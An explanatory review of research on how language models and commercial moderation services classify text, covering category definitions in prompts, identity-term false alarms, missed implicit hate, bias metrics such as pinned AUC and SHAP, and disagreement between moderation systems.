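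"Unknown" has no usual vocabulary, because it is a residual category for records that don't show the type of attack. The results for it therefore don't show that the models can't recognize a category when its usual words are missing. Meher argues that a model can't infer what the database's coders mean by "Unknown" without labelled examples. The prompt reserved the label for descriptions that are "vague or unclear", but none of its five examples had that label. A record can also give the precise date, place and victims without including how the attackers killed them.

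Even ConfliBERT classified 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" incidents in the full test set as armed assaults, so many of these records must look like armed assaults. If a record says only that assailants killed two farmers, a model that answers "armed assault" is guessing at something the record leaves out. A clearer rule in the prompt might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that because all six models received the same prompt.

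### Names, fitted definitions and dictionary definitions

Larson and Leach (2026) tested the effect of definitions directly in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. The collection sorts the pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and budget, and many researchers use it to test document classifiers. Its creators never published definitions of the types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after reviewing the pages.

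Some categories contain documents that their names don't suggest. "Presentation" includes press releases, "resume" includes business cards, and "budget" includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions. Scanned checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages that Larson and Leach reviewed and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so the new criteria assign them to "budget".

Four language models classified the text of 38,377 pages using three versions of a prompt. The first gave only the category names. The second added definitions fitted to the collection, including oddities like the check stubs. The third instead added dictionary definitions, such as defining a budget as an estimate of future income and expense. The models also classified 1,001 pages of the same types from other sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

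| Model | Tobacco pages: names only | Fitted definitions | Dictionary definitions | Other sources: names only | Fitted definitions | Dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

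Fitted definitions removed 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors on the tobacco pages and 17% of gpt-oss-20b's. Dictionary definitions made almost no difference to either model, though the test had enough pages to detect a change of half a percentage point. The gain therefore came from the information about the collection in the fitted definitions, not from the longer prompt. Training had presumably already taught the models the ordinary meaning of "budget", but not that this collection files check stubs under it.

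The results for the pages from other sources support this explanation. On those pages, fitted definitions had no clear effect on Maverick or gpt-oss-20b, and they made Qwen worse, with 49 correct answers lost and 11 gained. With names alone, all four models scored about 20 points higher on these pages than on the tobacco pages. A bare name seems to work fairly well when a collection uses it in the ordinary sense. It is riskier when the people who set the task mean something particular by it, as with the undefined term "DEI" in the 2025 review of US humanities grants.

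Definitions can also introduce errors. Maverick classified 3,654 more tobacco pages correctly with the fitted definitions but got 1,285 wrong that it had previously got right. Mistral did worse with either set of definitions than with names alone. Smaller models may have trouble applying 16 definitions at once, though Mistral's results alone can't establish that. The fitted definitions also put quotations and estimates under "invoice", while the audit's final criteria put them under "budget".

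Larson and Leach also tested a residual category by adding "none of the above" to each prompt and giving the models 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 types. They instructed the models to choose this option only for such documents, not because of uncertainty between two types.

With names only, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37% of the documents. It rejected 52% with fitted definitions and 59% with dictionary definitions. Maverick rejected only 3%, 7% and 8%. Mistral rejected no more than 20%, even though it often made up labels, such as "legal document", which the researchers counted as rejections. They didn't check how often the models rejected pages that did belong to one of the types, so the higher rates may only mean that a model rejected documents more readily.

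Maverick put more than 90% of the documents into categories where they didn't belong, even though it had a plain instruction about when to use the residual option and, in two of the prompts, a definition of every other category. A missing definition is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failure on "Unknown" in the attack records. The two categories aren't quite the same, since the residual option is for documents of another type and "Unknown" is for incidents with too little information.

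### Turkish idioms and a definition that was not enough

In English, "give" has its literal meaning in "give someone a pen", but in "give someone a kiss" the noun carries most of the meaning. Linguists call the second phrase a light verb construction. Turkish has many of these, such as *ilham vermek* ("to inspire", literally "to give inspiration"), which uses the same verb as giving someone a pen.

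Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, wrote 147 Turkish sentences to test whether models can distinguish light verb constructions from literal uses of the same verbs. A third of the sentences contained a light verb construction, a third used the same verbs literally, and a third were unrelated. Because the first two groups share the same verbs, a model can't tell them apart by the verb alone.

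The zero-shot prompt defined a light verb construction as one in which a noun carries the core meaning and the verb plays a lighter role, and it included an instruction to count fixed noun-and-verb idioms as well. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B found none of the 49 constructions, GPT-OSS-20B found 3 and Qwen 2.5 14B found 6. The three models correctly rejected between 86% and 100% of the literal uses.

Two versions of BERTurk, a smaller Turkish model trained on labelled sentences, found 67% and 80% of the constructions and correctly rejected 82% of the literal uses. The language models' overall accuracy, between 63% and 67%, would have hidden much of their failure, because always answering "no" would have scored 67%. Hateful posts that contain no slur can produce the same combination of few false alarms and many misses.

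Karakaş and Şimşek caution that their labelling policy differs from the annotations BERTurk learned from. Those annotations come from existing collections of parsed sentences, which may leave some light verb constructions unmarked and may also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. They therefore suggest only tentatively that training on labelled Turkish made the distinction easier to learn. The language models were also fairly small, and Llama 3.1 wasn't optimized for Turkish, so a stronger model might need only the definition.

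They then kept the definition and added labelled examples to the prompt. One version paired a light verb use with a literal use of the verb in question, and another gave such pairs for several verbs.

| Model | Definition only: constructions found (of 49) | False positives (of 98) | One pair of examples: found | False positives | Pairs for several verbs: found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
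| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 3 | 41 | 18 | 42 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6 | 11 | 24 | 2 | 35 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 | 43 | 61 | 43 | 43 |

Karakaş and Şimşek interpret this mainly as a shift in how readily the models answer "yes". That fits Llama, which went from finding nothing to flagging more than half of the sentences that had no light verb construction, but it doesn't fit Qwen. With pairs for several verbs, Qwen found 29 more constructions and made 4 fewer false positives. Answering "yes" more readily can't reduce false positives, so the examples must have helped Qwen tell the two uses apart. However, they used the same verbs as the test sentences, so the gain might not extend to other verbs.

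### Errors that remain after a definition

Some of the apparent errors on the tobacco documents were mistakes in the reference labels. Larson and Leach judged about 10.5% of the collection's labels to be wrong, including 31% of those in the "letter" category, where many pages are really memos. Excluding test pages whose labels they rejected raised Maverick's score. On the remaining pages, it scored 73.5% with only category names and 80.4% with fitted definitions.

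In other cases the text doesn't contain the evidence. "Handwritten" is a category in this collection, but a transcript usually doesn't show whether someone wrote the original by hand, and defining the category can't supply that information. Larson and Leach tested this with Jev 1.13, a commercial model designed to choose from a list of options. Given only the category names, it recognized 3% of the handwritten pages from their transcripts and 49% from images of the pages.

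Misleading category names still caused errors when Jev had the images. It recognized only 32% to 65% of the pages in "presentation", "budget" and "resume", which include the press releases, check stubs and business cards, whether it had the transcript or the image. Larson and Leach didn't give Jev their fitted definitions, but these are the errors such definitions are most likely to remove.

A useful definition of "Unknown" would have to specify which records the database's coders put there, including those that describe everything except the method of attack. The Turkish results suggest also adding a few labelled examples, and checking that the model doesn't then use "Unknown" for attacks whose type is clear.

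## Identity terms and coded insults: an audit of five moderation services

Hate speech classifiers can miss many hateful posts while raising few false alarms, as the models in the Turkish test did. They can also raise too many false alarms. Hateful posts often name the group they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate and flag harmless posts about gay people or Muslims. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services for both kinds of error, using four datasets and about five million queries sent between March and August 2024.

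These services are not zero-shot chat models. Perspective, from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, uses BERT models trained on labelled comments, and Google's Natural Language service uses a fine-tuned version of its PaLM 2 language model. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed little about their models. The audit therefore can't show how a chat model would handle the same posts. It is useful here because it documents marker errors in detail, and because the researchers found them using only each service's inputs and outputs.

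### How "gay" became a marker of abuse

Jigsaw had known for years that identity terms, the words that name social groups, caused false alarms. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

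The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a sixfold difference equal to a PMI of about 2.6 bits. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. So few harmless examples gave the classifier little basis for distinguishing an insult from a man describing himself. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

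An early Jigsaw classifier also gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82, according to slides on the website of Data Council, which runs data conferences.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms and were almost certainly harmless. The total difference in false positive rate between terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. The classifier's overall performance barely changed.

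The test used sentence templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", which a program filled with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The toxic ones were openly abusive, so the test couldn't show whether the added passages made the classifier more likely to miss coded insults.

### Error rates on open and coded hate

A website that uses a moderation service sends it a comment and receives scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as "insult" or "identity attack". The website chooses a threshold and decides what happens to comments that score above it, from deletion to human review. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann notes that small blogs and newspapers can easily use such services. The categories differ between companies, so the researchers picked those closest to each dataset's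 definition of hate and used the highest score among them.

ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences, most without slurs. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC, has real posts with many stereotypes and implications. HateXplain contains short, often openly abusive posts, and Civil Comments contains longer reader comments, averaging 48 words. The table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

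| Service | ToxiGen (mostly implicit) | SBIC (mostly implicit) | HateXplain (explicit, short) | Civil Comments (explicit, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.3 / 56.0 (corrected) | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
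| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

The published ToxiGen error rates for OpenAI, 5.6% and 33.2%, need correcting because they are inconsistent with the rest of their row. When half the texts are hateful, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates, which would be 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier report by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer from the same project, covers four of the services and gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which would mean an accuracy of 55.4%. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% fit both the published accuracy and the published F1, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point. The published rates make OpenAI the service that missed the fewest hateful texts on ToxiGen, but it apparently missed more than half of them.

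Perspective flagged almost no harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, Google missed only 4% of the hateful posts but flagged 76.8% of the others. Its accuracy there was 66.4%, not much better than a program that called every post hateful, which would have scored about 59%. (Hartmann and colleagues describe all their datasets as evenly balanced, but the HateXplain figures fit a collection with about 59% hateful posts.)

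A high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that a service can't tell the texts apart. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this without a threshold:

*AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one*

Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so hateful sentences usually scored higher than harmless ones, but most hateful sentences still fell below the threshold. A website could catch more of them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, so no threshold would have separated hateful from harmless posts well.

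The services scored much better on Civil Comments, but those results may not reflect how they perform on new text. Jigsaw released that dataset, and *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon probably trained on it as well. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports from its own tests, but only 0.70 on HateXplain and 0.74 on SBIC. A customer who relied on Jigsaw's figures would expect far fewer errors than Perspective made on those two datasets.

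### Comparing groups with pinned AUC

AUC can hide a bias against a group if an auditor calculates it separately for each group. Suppose a service gives these scores to four invented posts:

| | Hateful post | Harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions gay people | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't mention them | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In each row, the hateful post scores higher than the harmless one, so both groups have an AUC of 1. But the harmless post about gay people scores higher than the hateful post in the other row, so any threshold that flags both hateful posts also flags that harmless post.

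Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC to reveal such shifts:

*pinned AUC of a group = the AUC of a mixed dataset, half of it texts about that group and half of it texts drawn at random from the whole collection*

If the second row stands for the whole collection, the mixed dataset has four pairs, each with one hateful and one harmless post. The hateful post gets the higher score in three of the four, so the pinned AUC is 0.75.

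On ToxiGen, the pinned AUC for sentences about women ranged from 0.71 (Microsoft) to 0.90 (Perspective). For sentences about LGBTQIA+ people, it ranged from 0.49 (Microsoft) to 0.86 (OpenAI). Google scored 0.49 for sentences about Jewish people and 0.41 for those about disabled people. A value below 0.5 means harmless texts in the mixture tended to score higher than hateful ones.

Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. *Watching the Watchers* calls Google's many false alarms puzzling. The researchers could not entirely rule out a mistake of their own, though the problem remained when they selected different categories from Google's list. Some groups were also small. ToxiGen had only 202 sentences about women, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

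Pinned AUC, as its inventors showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), compares groups fairly only if every group has the same share of toxic texts. In the four-post example, suppose that two thirds of the posts about gay people are hateful instead of half. Every post keeps its score, but the pinned AUC rises from 0.75 to about 0.83 because there are fewer harmless posts for the service to get wrong.

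Borkan and colleagues produced the same effect with Perspective. When they removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the templates, the pinned AUC of an early version rose from 0.87 to 0.91. A later version scored 0.96 on the complete, balanced templates, so Jigsaw's repairs had reduced the bias considerably.

Hartmann and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by balancing hateful and harmless texts within each group. The overall HateXplain figures don't fit a balanced collection, so the group scores from that dataset should count for less. A low pinned AUC also doesn't show whether a group's scores are too high, which causes false alarms, or too low, which causes misses. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) therefore recommends five measures, each sensitive to a different kind of bias.

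### Swapping one word

Error rates can also differ between groups because the posts about one group are harder to judge, or because the reference labels are worse. Counterfactual substitution avoids much of this by comparing a text with a copy of itself. Hartmann and colleagues prepared 34 pairs of words, each with a term for a marginalized group and one for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" and "Christian" or "gay" and "straight". They swapped the terms and compared the scores:

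*substitution score = hate score with the dominant group's term − hate score with the marginalized group's term*

"Being Christian is fun" received an average hate score of 0.36 across the services, and "Being Muslim is fun" received 0.42. The substitution score is 0.36 − 0.42, or −0.06. A negative value means that the marginalized group's term makes the sentence look more hateful. (A description attached to one of the paper's figures reverses the sign, but the table and the main text agree on this version.)

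The researchers used 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates by Dixon and colleagues and another 9,190 from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had negative scores with every service and in every set of sentences. The average for gay people was −0.24, enough to raise a harmless post's score from 0.35 to 0.59, past a threshold of 0.5. Amazon had the largest bias overall and OpenAI the smallest. With Amazon, terms for Muslim and Jewish people raised the scores of harmless sentences.

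The differences were mostly smaller in hateful sentences, and Amazon's bias against Muslim and Jewish terms disappeared. If the rest of a sentence already brings the score close to 1, an identity term can't raise it much further, so an audit that used only abusive text could miss the bias.

Terms for Latino people usually received lower hate scores than "white", and the bias against terms for Asian people was small. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few attacks on these groups, which would also help explain why some services missed much of the hate against them. A service can therefore appear to treat a group favorably in a substitution test while failing to detect much of the hate against that group.

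Substitution scores also depend on the term chosen for comparison. "Being Black is fun" averaged 0.31 and "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33, which gives a substitution score of +0.02 and suggests no bias against Black people. But "Being Male is fun" averaged 0.18. Both color terms seem to raise a sentence's score, and subtracting one score from the other hides that increase.

The same effect may explain why replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference, even though Google flagged many harmless posts about Muslims. This puzzled the researchers, who suggested that related words such as "Islam" might be responsible, but "Islam" was already one of the 34 terms. Words for other religions, including "Christians" and "Mormon", were among the strongest contributors to Google's false alarms. The service may have given high scores to religious terms in general, which a comparison between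 two religions can't detect.

Some substitutions change what a sentence means. In one HateXplain post, a complaint that the Muslim world is exploiting Christians becomes a complaint that the Christian world is exploiting Christians. In another, "youre a transsexual" becomes "youre a straight". The list also pairs a language, "Arabic", with a religion, "Christian". A stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another, so the altered post can deserve a lower score.

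The templates mostly avoid this, but their sentences average five words and don't resemble ordinary posts. The HateXplain sentences are more realistic but badly unbalanced. Of the 4,140 with a Muslim term, 97% were hateful, which leaves about 120 harmless ones. Disability terms appeared in none of the templates and in only 31 HateXplain sentences, so we can't draw any conclusion about them from this test.

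### Estimating each word's contribution

Substitution tests only the words an auditor thought to list. Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in a text contributed to its score. SHAP replaces words with a placeholder, sends the altered text to the service and records how the score changes. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds.

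Suppose a service gives the text "gay pride" these invented scores:

| Visible words | Hate score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
| "pride" | 0.10 |
| "gay pride" | 0.40 |

The effect of a word depends on whether the other word is visible, so SHAP averages over both orders in which they can appear. For a text with the words A and B, the formula is:

*contribution of A = ½ × (score of A alone − score of neither) + ½ × (score of both − score of B alone)*

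For "gay" this gives ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.35. For "pride" it gives ½ × (0.10 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.50), or −0.05. The contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full text and the blank one. So "gay" raises the score, and "pride" lowers it slightly, but only when "gay" is also present.

A text of 20 words has more than a million combinations of visible and hidden words, and practical versions of SHAP test only some of them. To save queries, the researchers applied SHAP only to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that a service had misclassified. This still took more than a million queries, and querying two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. The researchers then grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged their contributions.

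The word "gay" was among the five strongest contributors to false alarms for OpenAI on ToxiGen and for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain. "Homosexuality" was among the top five for Amazon on ToxiGen. Identity terms made up 26 of Google's 50 strongest word groups.

The services tended to miss insults that contained pleasant or ordinary words. "Lucky" was among the top five such words for OpenAI, Google and Perspective on ToxiGen, and "health" was for OpenAI and Microsoft. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services gave these words too much weight and failed to detect the insults. Perspective missed one sentence that contains no slur and opens with the friendly words "i have nothing against hispanics", followed by an argument that they should stay in their own country.

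The evidence about "gay" is stronger than the evidence about "lucky" because the substitution test, which used different sentences and a different method, also found that "gay" raised scores. There was no such check for "lucky". SHAP was applied only to errors, so it can't show how often the same words helped a service reach the right answer. Microsoft's list for misses also includes fragments such as "ple" and "unce", which are hard to interpret. A sentence full of placeholders is unlike anything people post, so a service may respond to it oddly.

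### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Two of the researchers read a 5% sample of the errors (928 false alarms and 1,086 misses), because lists of words don't show what the misclassified posts were about. They consulted the SHAP values and sorted each error by its apparent cause. For each service, the table gives the main types of false alarm as a percentage of the false alarms they read.

| Type of false alarm | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
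|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful subject | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Slur in a harmless use | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reader thought the post was hateful | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Reader was unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

These percentages are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. Counter-speech accounts for 9% of false alarms at both Google and Perspective, but Google had many more false alarms in total. Perspective's low share for neutral mentions is consistent with Jigsaw's history of repairs, although "gay" still contributed to its false alarms on HateXplain.

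Descriptions of hateful subjects include news and research about prejudice. One sentence cited the Pew Research Center on discrimination against Jews in the United States. Every service except Perspective classified it as hate speech.

Counter-speech, which challenges hate, often has to quote or describe what it opposes. In one misclassified post, the writer complains about white people who use a racial slur and then excuse it as dark humor. The post contains the slur and names a racial group, so a system that relies on these markers can misclassify it as hateful. Earlier tests with HateCheck, a set of purpose-written examples, showed that Perspective struggled with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

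A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, sometimes with pride. The text alone may not be enough to classify it correctly, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving models more context, such as who is speaking and what the discussion is about. Dialects such as African American English accounted for another 1% to 7% of the false alarms.

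Implicit hate was the largest category of misses for every service, at 19% to 28%. Another 8% to 15% of misses used a new or altered name for a group instead of the usual identity term. A person can often guess the target from the context, but a classifier that depends on the usual term lacks its main marker. Words with positive associations accounted for 4% to 9% of misses.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a similar pattern in AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages overall, but only 7% of those in ToxiGen and 6% of those in another collection of implicit hate. The researchers then took 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of each group with a slur, after which AutoMod caught all 110.

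AutoMod also blocked 89.5% of a set of harmless sentences, written by GPT-4o, that used sensitive terms to teach or encourage, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. Open chat models with a zero-shot prompt caught far more of the hateful messages than AutoMod did. A separate team audited AutoMod but used ToxiGen and SBIC, as Hartmann and colleagues did. The AutoMod results are therefore good evidence that the problem extends beyond the five services, but weaker evidence that it extends beyond these datasets.

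### Disputed labels and updated services

Some of the apparent errors may have been correct decisions. The readers thought that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They also disagreed with each other fairly often. On posts that both read and neither marked as unsure, their Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For most of the sample, only one of them read each post.

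These doubts about the labels are too few to explain the high miss rates. The readers disputed or were unsure about 23% of Perspective's misses. Perspective missed about 75 of every 100 ToxiGen sentences labelled hateful, so if the same share applies there, about 17 of those misses would be doubtful. Removing them leaves 58 misses among 83 sentences, a false negative rate of 70% instead of 75%. The effect on ToxiGen could be larger, because the readers questioned its labels more often than HateXplain's.

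Machine-written sentences may also differ from what people post. But SBIC consists of real posts, and every service missed a larger share of the hateful content there than in either of the explicit datasets. The datasets define hate differently. Civil Comments, for example, has labels for toxicity, which includes rudeness toward anyone. These differences make it risky to compare exact rates between datasets, but they are unlikely to produce the same pattern in all five services.

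The audit tested the services as they were in 2024. That September, a few weeks after the last test, OpenAI introduced a new moderation model built on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). Its developer guide now uses this model. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes a fix much like the one Dixon and colleagues tried. Adding 69,000 selected synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version reduced bias "to some degree" and raised a measure of how well the model detected hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. These figures don't show how the current model would do on the audit's tests.

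Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many researchers have used its scores to measure toxicity on social media and in the output of language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for such research. Jigsaw had published more about its training data, thresholds and limitations than the other four companies in the audit. After the closure, outside researchers will be unable to repeat the tests on Perspective or check whether a surprising result was a mistake.

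## The same text judged by different models and political personas

Websites that relied on Perspective now have to choose another moderation system, and that choice affects which posts they remove. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared the scores that seven systems gave the same sentences. The systems were Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four chat models given a zero-shot prompt (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The OpenAI service was the newer moderation model, which is built on GPT-4o and came out too late for the audit by Hartmann and colleagues.

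### One set of sentences, seven systems

Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase. Most sentences ended with one of 70 calls for hostility or harm, which ranged from mild suggestions to specific instructions. A program combined every option with every other:

*2 openings × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings (70 calls, or none) = 958,500 sentences*

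The paper mentions 55 phrases, but its totals fit 54. Every group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, so any difference between two groups' scores from one system must come from the groups' names. This is counterfactual substitution with 125 terms instead of pairs. The groups included races, religions, sexual orientations, occupations, political camps and animal rights activists, and some of the names were slurs. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

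Each system gave every sentence a score from 0 to 1. The systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 (Perspective) to 0.943 (Mistral's moderation service). Fasching and Lelkes measured disagreement mainly by the standard deviation of a group's scores across the systems, which exceeded 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. This deviation was lowest, at 0.09, for the most severe anti-Black slur.

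That measure probably overstates how much the systems disagree. The paper gives "woke people" as an example of dramatic variation, yet the seven average scores for that group have a standard deviation of only about 0.18. The larger figures probably include variation between sentences scored by the same system. The systems' scores also aren't on a common scale. OpenAI's service flags a text as hate at about 0.40 and Mistral's only above 0.629, so a score of 0.6 counts as hate only on OpenAI's service.

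Comparing two groups within each system reduces this problem. The table gives average scores for six of the systems.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
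| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of the six for attacks on "woke people" and the second highest for the same attacks on Christians. So the systems differ in which groups they protect as well as in strictness, and even two products from the same company can differ in which groups they protect.

Scores varied most for groups based on education or on a specific interest, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for both. Anti-discrimination laws and platform rules often leave these groups out. Scores varied least for sexual orientation, at 0.19. Attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender had the highest average scores, from 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.50 for attacks on interest groups.

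### Friendly sentences about hated groups

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, partly because sentences about a few groups scored high. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored the same praise at 0.02 and 0.03.

The disagreement was also large for sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With anti-Black slurs, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate, but slurs are explicit, and the difficulty comes from the friendly wording around them. The experiment included no irony or allusion, so it didn't test how well the systems handle hate expressed without conventional hateful words.

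The chat models also gave a yes-or-no verdict. To find the score at which the verdict changed, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a curve for each group:

*P(verdict is "hate") = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))*

The threshold is −a ÷ b, the score at which this probability is one half. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, 0.5 for those about Asians and above 0.6 for those with anti-Black slurs. For Claude and GPT-4o, it was close to zero for sentences with some of the worst slurs.

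Fasching and Lelkes take this as a sign that the models apply different standards to different groups. They may be right, but the most extreme thresholds are weak evidence. Claude gave sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur an average score of 1.0, so there were hardly any low scores from which to estimate where its classification would change. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its threshold for them is estimated only from the ones it did score.

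### Bias or a different definition

Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left a definition of hate speech out of the prompt for the chat models. They define it as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. An insult to "woke people" isn't hate speech by that definition and should score low, but it should score high under a website's rule against abusing any group. The systems' disagreement therefore doesn't show which of them is biased.

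One way to investigate bias is to test which definition a model applies when the prompt gives none. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor thesis *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models ...*, Xiong (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, open models from Meta and Google. The models labelled posts as hateful or not, then answered questions about each post based on the Hate Speech Criteria framework. Xiong repeated both tasks with newly written cases because the existing ones might have been in the models' training data.

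Both models were accurate on the yes-or-no question and good at identifying the target group. They failed on dominance, a criterion about the social standing of the groups involved. Some definitions cover only attacks on groups with less power, so dominance can decide whether an insult to Christians counts. The models labelled almost all hostile speech as "dominating", apparently confusing a group's position in society with an aggressive tone. At least these two models seem not to apply the criterion, which makes it hard to defend their scores for different groups as a considered view about power.

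If different definitions caused most of the disagreement, a shared definition in the prompt should remove most of it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran a related test on nine models and five collections of posts, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful content. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately. After adjusting for differences in difficulty between collections, the correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation.

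When the prompt used narrow definitions borrowed from other collections, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few posts, and when it used broad ones, they flagged 9 to 13 points too many. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. Changing the model made a difference of only about 5 points on average.

But supplying the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across prompts, extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models had made without them. They could also introduce new errors. With one borrowed definition, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its errors but changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At its usual accuracy of 78%, that means about 162 corrections and 164 new errors per 1,000 posts.

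The remaining errors are not necessarily bias. The definition borrowed from the Fox News collection gave slightly better results than the collections' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), so some annotators may not have followed the definition they were given. Different definitions must cause some of the disagreement between moderation systems, but these experiments don't measure how much.

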